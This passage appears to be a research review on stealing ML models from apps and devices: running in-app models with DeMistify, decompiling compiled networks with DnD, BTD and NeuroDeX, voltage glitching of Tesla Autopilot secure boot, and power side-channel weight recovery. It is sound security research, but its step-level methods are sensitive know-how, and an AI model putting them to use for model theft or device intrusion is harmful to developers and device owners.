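Ren and colleagues' tool, DeMistify, automates on Android roughly what Pastuszak did by hand. It leaves the model in the app and runs it with the app's own code, which already passes the licence check, loads the model, prepares the input and interprets the output.

The researchers give the example of a finance app that lets customers log in with their face. The app verifies a licence file, loads its models through a native library, converts the camera image into the layout the library requires, and then checks whether a face was detected. Someone with only the model files would have to rebuild most of these steps.

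DeMistify first finds the library that runs the model and the parts of the app that call that library. It then groups closely connected pieces of code and identifies the few functions through which the rest of the app uses the model. It analyses the code to determine the order of the calls and the values they need, then starts the app on a phone, makes the calls with a test input, such as a photograph, and collects the result.

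Ren and colleagues started with 2,207 apps that use machine learning and removed those that crashed, contained garbled code or had no relevant function. They tested the remaining 1,511 and counted a success when the result matched the app's own output. They report 1,250 successes, which is 82.73% of the apps tested and 57% of the original 2,207.

It also varied with the way the apps stored their models. (The successes in the table add up to 1,252, two more than the reported total.)

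| Model storage | Apps | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Readable standard format | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Custom format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |

Custom formats can prevent someone from opening a copied model file with ordinary software, but extraction here succeeded at a higher rate for apps with custom formats than for apps with readable models. This is possibly because many apps with custom formats use the same few commercial software kits, so a method that works for one app works for others.

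Apps with encrypted models had the lowest success rate. Ren and colleagues describe their tool as highly resilient to model protection, which fits the results for custom formats much better than those for encryption. The two studies also use "unprotected" differently. ModelXRay checks only for encryption, so it would count most of the custom-format apps as unprotected.

DeMistify produces the model's answers without extracting its weights, but those answers can still help an attacker fool the model. In one experiment, the researchers had an app judge how likely the people in a set of photographs were to be smiling, and trained a substitute model on its answers. They then altered pictures to fool the substitute and tried them on the original. The altered pictures fooled the original 11% of the time when the substitute was trained on 3,000 pictures, and 42% of the time when it was trained on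 24,000.

### What the counts can show

All the large samples described here are several years old.

| Study | Sample | Date | Apps | With models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | New, trending and recently updated Android apps | By 2020 | 46,753 | 1,468 (3.1%) |
| Ren and colleagues | Top free apps on Google Play | September 2021 | 427,471 | 2,207 (0.5%) |
| Hu and colleagues | iPhone apps from three sources | To September 2022 | 2,907 | 334 (11.5%) |

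The percentages do not show a trend, because the researchers chose their apps differently. The 2021 sample is so large that it must include many apps with few users, while the iPhone sample favors popular apps and apps likely to contain models. Hu and colleagues started with 2,312 top free apps, of which 190 (8%) contained models. They then added 205 apps found by searching for typical machine-learning functions and 390 whose Android versions were already known to contain models. Models were present in 20% of the first added group and 27% of the second, which raised the average.

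The 334 iPhone apps contained 1,883 models. Core ML was the most common framework but accounted for only 638 of the 1,744 models whose framework the researchers could confirm. They counted a model only if they could load it and run it on random data, so they probably missed encrypted models. The study therefore doesn't show how many iPhone apps encrypt their models.

In their 2026 review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues report a much larger count, crediting Nayan and colleagues with extracting 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. This count needs checking before anyone relies on it, because Nayan and colleagues give 16,500 as the number of apps that another team collected from Google Play for a 2019 study. That team extracted 211 models. Tsiatsikas and colleagues may have mistaken the number of apps for a number of models, or the match may be a coincidence.

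Samples of popular apps can show that widely installed products contained readable models and that copying them took little skill. They can't establish what share of all apps contained such models. They also can't establish how many of the models were worth stealing, because a small face detector from a free toolkit counts the same as a company's most valuable model.

These counts also miss models that an app downloads after installation. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained a machine-learning library but no model, presumably for this reason. The gap probably matters more now. The average model in the iPhone study was 0.45 MB, while the Gemini Nano file that Chrome downloads is about 4 GB. The older counts mostly describe small image models, so they are a poor guide to how developers store language models on phones today.

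### When a copied file does not work

Someone who has a complete, decrypted model file may still be unable to use it. Sun and colleagues estimated that more than 81% of the apps in their study contained directly usable models, meaning models that take standard inputs, such as images, and run on common frameworks. That estimate is probably too high, because a model can load without error and still give wrong answers if the input pixels are scaled incorrectly, as the tests in *ML-EXray* showed.

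A model file may not load if it uses custom operators that the standard runtime lacks, such as one that removes overlapping boxes from an object detector's output. The file contains the operator's name and settings, but the code that performs the calculation is in the app. Someone who has only the file can see where the operator belongs in the graph, but has to find its code or write a replacement. If the replacement produces output of the right dimensions, the model will run even when the calculation is wrong.

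Not knowing what a model's inputs mean can be an equally serious obstacle. Sun and colleagues examined a malware detector whose developer had encrypted the list of inputs but not the model itself. The model took more than a thousand inputs, such as the permissions that an app requests, and without the list nobody could tell which input stood for which permission. The researchers recovered the list from the running app after the app had decrypted it.

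Ren and colleagues could not run two models, even with an app's own code, because they had no suitable input. One model needed an electrocardiogram, and the other needed data on road conditions.

Someone who copies a language model's weights may still lack its tokeniser, which gives each piece of text a number. The weights include a row of values for every number, but not the text it stands for. If the original tokeniser assigns 4127 to "skin" and a replacement assigns it to "train", the model processes a user's "train" as "skin". The model also produces its answer as numbers, so the replacement turns those into the wrong words too. Some model files include the tokeniser, but other products keep it in a separate file or in the app's code.

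Hu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over 60% of the models in commercial apps resemble public pre-trained models in structure. If a copied model is missing its input settings or tokeniser, someone who recognises the public model it resembles can try the published ones. These may not work, because developers can change either when they adapt the model to their product.

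## Recovering models from compiled code

When a developer compiles a model into machine code, the product contains no model file to copy. Model decompilation rebuilds the model's graph and weights from that code. Several research tools can do this for image models. The best produce copies whose outputs almost exactly match those of the originals, although a person sometimes has to correct a few mistakes first.

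### Why an ordinary decompiler is not enough

Decompilers for ordinary software, such as Ghidra and IDA Pro, translate machine instructions into C-like code. Given a compiled convolution, they produce nested loops that multiply and add numbers at memory addresses. A reader would still have to work out that the loops perform a convolution, how big its grid of weights is, and which operator supplies its input.

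The C code is also hard to read. Wu, Kim and colleagues explain in *DnD* that general decompilers do not recognise vector instructions, which do the same calculation on several numbers at once, so they output long loops full of operations on individual bits. A deep-learning compiler also generates a separate routine for each operator to suit its dimensions. Two convolutions in the same network can therefore look quite different, and both change with the compiler or processor, so searching for a fixed pattern of code does not work.

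Recovery is possible because every operator has an exact mathematical definition. A compiler can rearrange a convolution's loops or use vector instructions, but the routine must still compute a convolution. A tool that recovers the formula can identify the operator whichever compiler produced the code.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *BTD*, the slides for a conference talk, that a compiled network has only one execution path. One input in the right format, even a meaningless image, therefore makes every operator run. Most software takes different paths for different inputs, so one run reveals only part of the program. Copying a model through queries takes many inputs, which have to resemble the ones it normally receives.

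This is true of the image networks in these studies, but would not be true of a model that runs different parts of itself for different inputs, as some large language models do.

### Identifying and connecting the operators

A compiler usually turns each operator, or each group of fused operators, into one routine. The tools identify these routines in different ways.

DnD, the tool that Wu and colleagues built, uses symbolic execution. It follows the machine code with symbols in place of actual numbers, which produces a formula for the routine's output. For a simple convolution with a 2 × 2 grid of weights, the formula is

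$$\text{out}_{i,j} = \sum_{u=0}^{1}\sum_{v=0}^{1} \text{in}_{i+u,\,j+v} \cdot w_{u,v}$$

DnD compares this formula with templates that the researchers made by compiling known operators and analysing them in the same way. A convolution and a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, are both sums of products, so their formulas have the same form. DnD tells them apart by counting loops, because a fully connected layer needs two and a convolution needs at least four.

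BTD (short for "bin to DNN"), the decompiler by Liu and colleagues, labels routines using a small neural network trained on the machine instructions of known operators. It splits instruction names into pieces, so that two multiplication instructions with slightly different names share a piece. It can also give one routine several labels, as fused operators require.

Routines in programs built with the TVM compiler check the dimensions of their inputs and outputs, and *NeuroDeX* reads the dimensions from these checks to identify each routine's operator. For example, a routine that turns a 1 × 1000 × 1 × 1 tensor into a 1 × 1000 tensor must be the flatten operator. If the dimensions fit several operators, the tool uses GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to select one based on the decompiled code. Programs from the Glow compiler lack these checks, so the language model has to select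 from all the operators the tool supports.

To rebuild the graph, a tool then has to find out which operator feeds which. BTD and NeuroDeX run the program and record the memory addresses that each routine receives. If a convolution writes its results to address 5000, and a ReLU reads from 5000 and writes to 8000, the convolution must feed the ReLU. If a later addition reads from both addresses, the network has a shortcut that carries the convolution's results past the ReLU. DnD works out the addresses from its formulas, without running the program.

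Liu and colleagues found that the connections BTD recovered matched the original graph in every program that TVM had compiled without optimisation. They could not compare the graphs of optimised programs directly, because fusion changes the graph. Instead, they recompiled the recovered models and compared their behaviour with that of the original programs.

### The dimensions of a small convolution

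A convolution's weights can't be used without its dimensions. These include the size of its kernel (the grid of weights) and the number of channels (separate layers of values) that it reads and produces. Liu and colleagues use a convolution with a 3 × 3 input to explain how BTD infers these dimensions.

BTD records the routine's instructions as it runs, discards those that do not affect the output, and derives a formula for a single output value. In the example, this formula uses four 4-byte input values, which start 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes from the start of the first. Suppose the tool also finds that the weights occupy 32 bytes and the outputs another 32.

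| Observation | Calculation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0 and 4 are neighbours, followed by a gap | A run of two values | The kernel is 2 × 2 |
| One output value uses four inputs | 4 / (2 × 2) = 1 | One input channel |
| The second run starts at byte 12 | 12 / 4 = 3 | Each input row has three values |
| The weights occupy 32 bytes | 32 / 4 = 8, and 8 / (1 × 2 × 2) = 2 | Two output channels |
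| The outputs occupy 32 bytes | 32 / 4 = 8, and 8 / 2 = 4 | Each output channel is 2 × 2 |

The calculation assumes that kernels, inputs and outputs are square, as they usually are in image networks.

The tool still needs the stride, the number of positions that the kernel moves at each step. It follows from the equation

$$O = \left\lfloor \frac{I + 2P - K}{S} \right\rfloor + 1$$

Here O is the height of the output, I the height of the input, K the height of the kernel and S the stride. P is the padding, the width of any border of zeros around the input, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With I = 3, K = 2 and no padding, the output height is 2 for a stride of 1, which matches the table, and 1 for a stride of 2.

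BTD determines the padding by comparing the input with the previous operator's output. If the previous operator had produced only a single value, the 3 × 3 input would have to include a border of zeros one value wide. *NeuroDeX* describes a simpler method that tries combinations of stride and padding, from the smallest upwards, until one satisfies the equation. More than one combination can satisfy it. For example, an input height of 5, a kernel height of 3 and an output height of 3 fit both a stride of 1 without padding and a stride of 2 with a padding of 1.

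Real convolutions need much more computation than this example. The record of a single convolution can reach hundreds of gigabytes, so Liu and colleagues record only one pass through the outermost loop. For an average convolution compiled with Glow, this shorter record still contained 12.5 million instructions. Removing those that did not affect the output left about 104,000, few enough for symbolic execution.

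Average pooling replaces each patch of an image with its mean, and a constant in the compiled code reveals the patch size. For a 7 × 7 patch, the code multiplies by 0.020408, which is 1/49. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch, so it involves no such constant. For max pooling, NeuroDeX records a real input and output, then simulates different patch sizes until one reproduces the output exactly.

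### Reading out the weights

Once a tool has located a routine's weights and determined their dimensions, it copies them from memory during a run. It then restores their usual order by inferring how the compiler regrouped them. BTD did this correctly for 33 of 34 convolutions that TVM had regrouped in a common way.

In the remaining case, BTD failed to recover about 73,000 of the 11.7 million weights (0.6%) in ResNet18, a widely used image network, and the rebuilt network did not behave like the original. Liu and colleagues used the original weights, which an outsider would not have, to correct the affected layer and show that the rest of the model was right.

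BTD's results for ResNet18 cover 11,703,912 numbers with TVM's optimisations off and 11,684,712 with them on. The difference of 19,200 comes from folding batch normalisation, which merges five numbers into one for each of the network's 4,800 normalised channels.

Liu and colleagues tested each recovered image model by rebuilding it in PyTorch, compiling it again with the same compiler and comparing labels and confidence scores on 100 images. All the models except ResNet18 matched on every image. The researchers also moved recovered models from ordinary processors to GPUs by compiling them with different settings. A recovered model can also be patched, and it gives testers the gradients that a compiled program lacks.

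### Three decompilers compared

| | DnD | BTD | NeuroDeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Processor types | 32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm, x86 | x86 | 64-bit Arm, x86 |
| Identifies operators with | Formula templates | A trained classifier | Dimensions and a language model |
| Runs the program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Programs tested | 15 | 65 | 96 |
| Weights in the largest model | 3.4 million | 138 million | 138 million |
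| Quantised programs tested | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Wu and colleagues tested DnD on 15 programs, which they made by compiling only three networks for different processors. All 15 recovered models had the same structure as the originals and gave the same labels for 10,000 test inputs. The researchers also tried DnD on a development board with an NXP microcontroller. They copied the program off the board through its debugging port, and the recovered model agreed with the board on all 1,000 test images.

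A sample of 37 popular models used 70 kinds of operator in total. DnD could make templates for 59 of those operators, enough to cover every operator in 30 of the models. This gives an estimate of how far the method would extend, but it is weaker evidence than decompiling the models would be.

BTD processed its 65 programs in 60 hours and produced a correct model for 59 of them. The paper's introduction gives an error rate of less than 0.1% for the weights of VGG16, the largest network, when compiled with TVM, but the detailed results list no errors among its 138 million weights.

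*NeuroDeX* reports that, on four networks, BTD took on average 2.8 times as long as its own method for optimised TVM programs and nearly 13 times as long for Glow programs. For one network compiled with Glow, BTD took 72 minutes and NeuroDeX took 5. These times exclude the initial work by an ordinary decompiler.

The same paper classes DnD as unable to handle compiler optimisations. This seems too harsh, since Wu and colleagues show how DnD separates a fused convolution and ReLU and reconstructs loops the compiler unrolled. Liu and colleagues make the milder criticism that DnD's evaluation did not explore optimisations in depth, which is fair because it tested only three networks.

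### The dispute over BTD's test data

Liu and colleagues report that, before any correction, BTD correctly identified at least 98% of the routines in each test network, and all of them in Glow programs. *NeuroDeX* questions these figures, reporting that about 57.9% of BTD's training data for TVM and 18.3% for Glow also appeared in the test data. NeuroDeX's developers removed the overlap, retrained BTD's classifier with the default settings and tested it on the same six image networks.

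The table gives the share of routines that each tool identified correctly, averaged across the six networks. The ranges cover three versions of each compiler.

| Compiler | BTD, as published | BTD, retrained | NeuroDeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVM, no optimisation | About 99.8% | 61–80% | 99–100% |
| TVM, full optimisation | 99.5–99.8% | 55–70% | 96–100% |
| Glow | 100% | 73–79% | 95–98% |

In the worst case, an optimised version of the network MobileNetV2, the retrained classifier identified only 3% of the routines.

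Liu and colleagues had kept their test networks out of the training data. The overlap probably arose because different image networks contain many of the same layers, which compile to the same code. BTD's classifier could then score well by recognising routines from its training data.

Part of this advantage would carry over to real products, because many of them use standard networks. The retrained figures are a better guide for unfamiliar networks, but they may be too pessimistic, because removing the overlap took away more than half of the classifier's training data for TVM. A competing team did the retraining, and nobody else seems to have repeated it.

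Accuracy also depends on how answers are scored. BTD's classifier gives a separate yes or no for each kind of operator. When each answer is scored separately, a classifier that mistakes one of 20 kinds for another still gets 18 of 20 answers right, or 90%. Scored this way, the retrained classifier reached 94.6% to 98.5%. But Liu and colleagues write that they counted a routine as correct only if the label described exactly the right operation, so lenient scoring probably does not explain their results.

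The dispute is only about identifying operators. *NeuroDeX* reports that after its developers corrected the wrong operator labels, BTD's remaining steps recovered all the models in the comparison.

### What people still have to correct

NeuroDeX identified 99.22% of operators correctly in TVM programs and 97.62% in Glow programs before correction. A single wrong operator can spoil a whole model, so the share of models recovered without errors is more informative. In a test of 12 networks, each compiled with a recent version of TVM with and without optimisation, NeuroDeX recovered the operators and settings of 18 of the 24 programs without errors, and the other six needed correction. The paper reports 100% agreement between recovered models and original programs after correction.

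Of NeuroDeX's operator errors, 36% occurred because the compiler had split one operator into several routines. The tool can fix these by matching known patterns. Another 14% involved activation functions such as ReLU, and the tool finds these by comparing values inside the recovered network with those in the running program. The remaining 50% had no common cause. They cause a crash when the model is rebuilt, and a person then has to read the decompiled code to find the right operator.

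Errors in an operator's settings were rarer and often obvious. In one case, the code multiplied by 0.00591716, which is 1/169 and indicates a 13 × 13 patch, but the language model gave the size as 17.

BTD has rules that catch some impossible results. When it processed ResNet18 compiled without optimisation, it inferred that a convolution had 8.44 output channels. Because the number of channels must be whole, BTD recalculated the dimensions from the neighbouring operators and got them right. Another rule removes the label "ReLU" from a routine whose formula doesn't take a maximum.

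None of BTD's rules detected the misread weights in the optimised ResNet18. An error like this is harder to deal with than a crash because the numbers fit the expected dimensions. Running the original program and the copy on the same inputs can still reveal that something is wrong, but finding the faulty layer requires knowledge of both neural networks and machine code.

The choice of language model also affects how much correction NeuroDeX needs. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 identified at least 93% of operators in every test, but GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, identified only 31–37% in Glow programs. The paper nonetheless concludes that the tool is not sensitive to the choice of model. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so operator identification would probably work better today.

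### Quantised models

Quantised models are harder to recover. Their weights are integers, and the compiler has usually merged the scale factors with other constants.

Suppose a layer's inputs have a scale of 0.05, its weights 0.02 and its outputs 0.5. The routine can multiply and add the integers, then multiply the total by 0.05 × 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.002. If the input scale were 0.1 and the weight scale 0.01, this constant would still be 0.002 and the code would be identical, but a stored weight of 38 would stand for 0.38 instead of 0.76.

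The constant may be hard to recognise because the program uses integers for this step as well. In an example from *NeuroDeX*, the code multiplies by a ten-digit integer and then drops the last 40 binary digits. This amounts to multiplying by about 0.0017.

TVM can quantise a model with one scale for all operators or use sample data to choose a scale for each. With one scale, NeuroDeX calculates approximate weights directly. If the scales differ, the weights it recovers for each layer are wrong by an unknown factor. To find these factors, NeuroDeX runs the original program on a set of images, records the outputs and trains the copy to reproduce them. This training changes only the unknown factors, so it needs far less data than training a whole network.

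The researchers tested this on eight programs, made by quantising four image networks in both ways. On average, the copy's top prediction matched the original program's label 72% of the time, and its top five predictions included that label 86% of the time. With separately chosen scales, the top prediction matched at least 73% of the time for every network. With a single scale, the lowest match rate was 26.4%. *NeuroDeX* attributes the poor results to the two smallest networks, whose outputs are more sensitive to an error in the scale.

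For comparison, the researchers trained networks from scratch with the correct graph and the same 5,000 images. Out of 1,000 possible labels, these networks chose the same one as the original model at most 0.6% of the time. So the extracted integers contain most of the information needed to make the copy.

The 72% also understates what someone could recover. NeuroDeX converts the model to ordinary decimal weights because these are easier to reuse, and the conversion causes much of the loss. The compiled program contains every integer and constant it needs to produce its answers, so a tool could in principle rebuild the same integer arithmetic and match the original exactly, without finding the separate scales. That would be enough for an auditor who wants to reproduce the product's behaviour, but less convenient for someone who wants to train the model further.

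### Larger models, other chips and other compilers

Nearly all the models in these tests classify images. The largest, VGG16, has 138 million weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 58 times as many. BTD also recovered three small text models. Liu and colleagues had trouble producing test programs for two of these because TVM and Microsoft's NNFusion either crashed or compiled the models incorrectly, and only the newest version of Glow compiled both correctly.

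According to *NeuroDeX*, there was no mature way in 2025 to compile a large language model into a standalone program for a small device. The software that runs such models usually loads the weights from a separate file, so someone who wants the weights of a language model on a phone is more likely to need the methods for finding and decrypting files than a decompiler. Language models compiled into standalone programs would probably be difficult to decompile, according to the paper, because the compiler breaks their attention layers into many small operators with complicated connections.

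The three tools in the comparison read code for ordinary processors, not for GPUs or neural accelerators. Wu and colleagues explain that accelerators use many different instruction sets, which general analysis tools do not support. NVIDIA provides a program that lists the instructions in its GPU code, but the company keeps most details of those instructions secret. Still, compiling a model for a GPU does not necessarily hide it better. Liu and colleagues found that TVM's GPU output included a library with detailed information about the model, and they considered standalone programs for ordinary processors the harder case.

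The tools also rely on knowledge of how particular compilers work. Most of the evidence concerns TVM and Glow, and Glow's developers have since archived the project. Some other compilers make recovery easier. With NNFusion, for example, BTD can identify an operator from the library function the program calls and read the operator's dimensions from the values passed to that function.

In *LibSteal*, Zhang, Wang and Wu extracted models from compiled libraries, but *NeuroDeX* describes the accuracy of the recovered models as relatively low. In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy with a method that observes a running program and does not depend on the compiler. They used it on a program from a closed-source compiler and on programs in which a general runtime carries out the operators. According to *NeuroDeX*, this method supports only 12 kinds of operator.

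All these methods need a readable copy of the program, so encryption has to be overcome first. The three decompilers in the comparison also assume the developer has not deliberately scrambled the code. Liu and colleagues expect that scrambling the instructions would make operators harder to identify, and scrambling the stored data would make the order of the weights harder to recover. Deep-learning compilers did not offer such scrambling as a standard feature when *NeuroDeX* appeared, and the paper warns that some forms could make a model slower or less accurate.

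## Reading weights from the hardware

Encryption and compilation can hide weights from someone who studies a product's software, but the hardware still has to store the weights and calculate with them. Someone with the device can try to read its storage or memory directly, or infer the weights from a side channel such as power use. If the device's protections fail, an attacker can read the whole model at once. Side channels reveal the weights in small pieces, and so far researchers have used them to recover only small networks or the first layers of larger ones.

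### Encrypted storage, secure boot and debug ports

A device keeps its files in a storage chip and copies the weights into working memory when it runs the model. If the chip is unprotected, a person can remove it, read it with another computer and look for the model file.

Storage encryption should prevent an attacker from reading the weights off a removed storage chip, because the processor holds the key and the chip contains only encrypted data. Encryption does not stop software on the device from reading the weights, because the processor decrypts files for any program with permission to read them.

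Secure boot should stop people from running their own software with such permissions. When the device starts, code built permanently into the processor checks the signature of the first program before running it. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system.

Debug ports let engineers pause a processor and read its memory during development. Manufacturers often lock them before sale, since an open port can make the other two protections useless. Wu and colleagues copied their compiled model from the NXP board through such a port.

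### Tesla's Autopilot computer

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used voltage glitching to get past secure boot on the computer that runs Tesla's driving assistant, Autopilot. Voltage glitching means briefly lowering a chip's supply voltage so that it makes a mistake, such as accepting software it should reject. The researchers worked on an HW3 unit from a recent car, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024).

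The researchers presented the attack at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. According to their summary, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they gained full administrative control and could extract any code and user data from the system. They also extracted several cryptographic keys, including the unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. The summary says the hardware protects Autopilot's machine-learning models but does not list weights among what the team extracted.

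A similar attack worked on the next version, HW4. On the one chip the researchers measured, about one attempt in 206 succeeded, or one success roughly every six seconds. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe a separate layer of protection for the weights. The computer downloads the weights encrypted, and Tesla's servers send the key, also encrypted. A safety processor decrypts the key, and the system then decrypts the weights inside the neural accelerator's secure memory. The decrypted weights never leave that memory.

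The researchers nonetheless list the weight encryption key among the things they could extract. At one point the decrypted key is in the safety processor's ordinary memory, where an attacker who controls that processor can presumably read it. An attacker who also had the encrypted weights could probably decrypt them on another computer. The slides document access to the key, but they show no decrypted weights and no part of the network running outside the car. Besides the weights, a working copy of the model would need the graph and the code that prepares the camera images.

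The attack does not seem to have exposed the chip's master keys. The encryption circuit can use keys from slots that programs cannot read, and Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend using these slots wherever possible.

The protections also affect people who have no interest in copying the model. According to the 2023 summary, the protections block access to camera recordings that could help crash investigators. Kühnapfel and colleagues say their access could also be used to check privacy and test the network for weaknesses, and they warn that the opportunity for outside analysis is closing.

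An attacker can also defeat secure boot without causing a glitch at every start. In *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze (2025) describes finding a flaw in the permanent start-up code of NVIDIA's Tegra X2 processor and shows that an attack using it also works on Autopilot hardware. That hardware is presumably the 2016 and 2017 versions, which used an NVIDIA processor, rather than HW3 or HW4. A manufacturer generally can't correct permanent code with a software update, so such a flaw can last as long as the device.

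### Guessing a weight from power use

The power a chip uses varies slightly with the numbers it processes, and so does the electromagnetic field around it. Correlation power analysis uses these variations to work out secret numbers. The technique comes from cryptography, where researchers use it to recover keys from devices such as smart cards.

A neural network computes a weighted sum in steps. Each step multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to the sum so far:

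$$z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $w_i$ is the weight, and $z_i$ is the running sum before this step, which starts at zero. Someone who knows the inputs and has already recovered the earlier weights can calculate $z_i$. They then try every plausible value of $w_i$, calculate the new sum for each, and predict the power use. They commonly assume that power use rises with the number of ones in the sum's binary form (its Hamming weight).

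Suppose the sum so far is 1 and the weight is either 3 or 5. The attacker runs the network four times with different inputs and measures the power at this step, in arbitrary units.

| Input | Sum if the weight is 3 | Ones | Sum if the weight is 5 | Ones | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (000100) | 1 | 6 (000110) | 2 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 10 (001010) | 2 | 16 (010000) | 1 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 16 (010000) | 1 | 26 (011010) | 3 | 12.2 |
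| 7 | 22 (010110) | 3 | 36 (100100) | 2 | 15.9 |

The measurements rise and fall with the predictions for a weight of 3. Their correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.998 for 3 and −0.37 for 5, so the attacker keeps 3. The attacker doesn't need to know how much power a single bit uses, because correlation depends only on the pattern of rises and falls. The attacker then calculates the new sums and moves on to the next weight.

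Another way to predict power is to count the bits that change when the new sum overwrites the old one. This count is called the Hamming distance. For example, replacing 1 (000001) with 4 (000100) changes two bits.

Working on one weight at a time keeps the search manageable, because a 16-bit decimal number between −5 and 5 has only about 35,000 possible values and a computer can test them all. But the attacker has to know the network's architecture and the exact order in which the chip adds the products. They also need many recordings of the chip at work, known as traces, because a real measurement contains far more noise than the one in the example.

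### What earlier attacks recovered

Batina and colleagues' 2019 attack, CSI-NN, measured the electromagnetic emission of microcontrollers. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), it recovered both the architecture and the weights of neural networks, but this line of research has generally covered toy examples or, at most, the first two layers of larger networks.

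Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extended the method to GPUs in *BarraCUDA*. They attacked NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computers that run models in products such as cameras and drones. GPUs are harder to attack because they run many calculations in parallel and their timing varies. The Jetson GPUs also have faster clocks, at 625 and 920 MHz, than the microcontrollers in CSI-NN, which ran at 20 and 84 MHz.

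The researchers removed each computer's heat sink, cooled the chip with a fan and held a probe near the capacitors beside it. They first practised on an identical device, where they could set the weights themselves and find out when each one affected the signal. They also studied the machine code that TensorRT produced to learn the order of the additions. Their target was a version of EfficientNet, an image network with millions of weights.

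| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weight | 16-bit decimal | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record them | 10 days | 1 day |

The 8-bit weights needed fewer traces, but the attack was practical only on the first layer. The Orin Nano's GPU multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products to the sum in a single instruction. An attacker therefore has to guess four weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. The first layer avoided this problem because its input had only one channel. In a separate test on a single fully connected layer, the researchers avoided it by setting three of every four inputs to zero. This is harder in deeper layers, where the inputs come from earlier layers.

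Computing time is another obstacle. After the researchers had recorded and aligned the traces, each 16-bit weight took about six minutes to extract. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years, although many computers could share the work. Horvath and colleagues write that they lacked the means to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

The figure of 9,564 parameters may also overstate how many BarraCUDA recovered exactly. Qaiss and colleagues later simulated the attack and adjusted the noise until the results were consistent with BarraCUDA's, relying partly on private communication with its developers. The simulated attack recovered 86% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76% of the second's. Following BarraCUDA's approach, they gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights, so one mistake could not lead to others.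 BarraCUDA's tests also used random weights rather than trained ones.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side channels, concludes from BarraCUDA that even closed commercial GPU platforms are susceptible. Signals from these platforms do reveal individual weights, but BarraCUDA did not recover a working network.

A processor's cache keeps recently used data in fast memory, and an attacker can sometimes work out from timing which parts of memory a model has just used. The pattern of memory use depends mainly on the model's layers and their sizes, and much less on the values of the weights, so cache attacks are better suited to recovering a model's architecture than its weights. The architecture is still useful to an attacker because correlation power analysis requires it. DeepCache, which Huang and colleagues list among the side-channel methods for stealing models from phones,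 uses the cache channel.

### Attacking whole networks in simulation

Qaiss and colleagues tested how well correlation power analysis could recover weights under ideal conditions. They simulated an attacker who sees the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum, without noise. The attacker also knows the architecture and does not have to recover the batch normalisation parameters. The targets were trained networks that sort small photographs into ten classes.

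For comparison, the researchers simulated an attack on AES, a widely used cipher. The table shows how many traces are needed to recover the exact AES key or to make a copy of a network that is as accurate as the original.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 (first round) | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
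| VGG11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

Recovering the exact weights was harder still. Even 150,000 traces did not give every weight of the eight-layer network.

Depth seems to matter more than the number of weights. ResNet18 has only slightly more weights than VGG11 but nearly twice as many layers. The attempt on ResNet18 failed in the second-to-last layer after about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. In VGG11, 500 traces were enough to approximate the second layer, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth. Three networks are a small sample for such a general claim, but the figures for individual layers support it.

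Even a little noise greatly increased the number of traces the attack needed. With a noise standard deviation of 4 bits, making a working copy of the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With 8 bits it took about 400,000, and with 16 bits even 800,000 were not enough.

The noise level that matched BarraCUDA's results was 850 bits, far more than the 16 ones a 16-bit number can contain. At that level, the researchers attacked a trained EfficientNet with 12.24 million traces, this time without correcting the attacker's earlier mistakes. They exactly recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's 864 weights and 1.7% of the second layer's weights.

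These results may be too pessimistic for some devices. The noise estimate comes from one set of measurements, and a better probe or a quieter chip would reduce the noise. The simulation also covers only 16-bit decimals. Qaiss and colleagues note that integer weights may be easier to recover, and many models on small devices use 8-bit integers.

### Rounding and lack of variety

Rounding is one reason networks are harder to attack than ciphers. An attacker can easily reject a slightly wrong guess at a cipher key because it leads to very different predictions. But a slightly wrong weight changes the sum only slightly, and rounding often removes the difference.

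Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, the input is 0.5, and the candidate weights are 0.123 and 0.124. The products are 0.0615 and 0.0620. If the sum so far is zero, the chip stores a different number for each candidate. But if the sum so far is 50, the new sums are 50.0615 and 50.0620, and the chip rounds both to 50.1. The predicted power use is then the same for both candidates, so even a perfect measurement cannot separate them.

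The 16-bit format in the simulation also keeps only about three significant digits. Sums tend to grow as the chip adds more products, so rounding hides more of the effect of later weights and makes them harder to recover. For the first weight in a sum, a candidate one step away from the right value gave the same result for about 25% of inputs. For the second weight the figure was about 50%, and it approached 100% late in long sums. More traces help only if they include inputs for which the candidate and the right value give different results.

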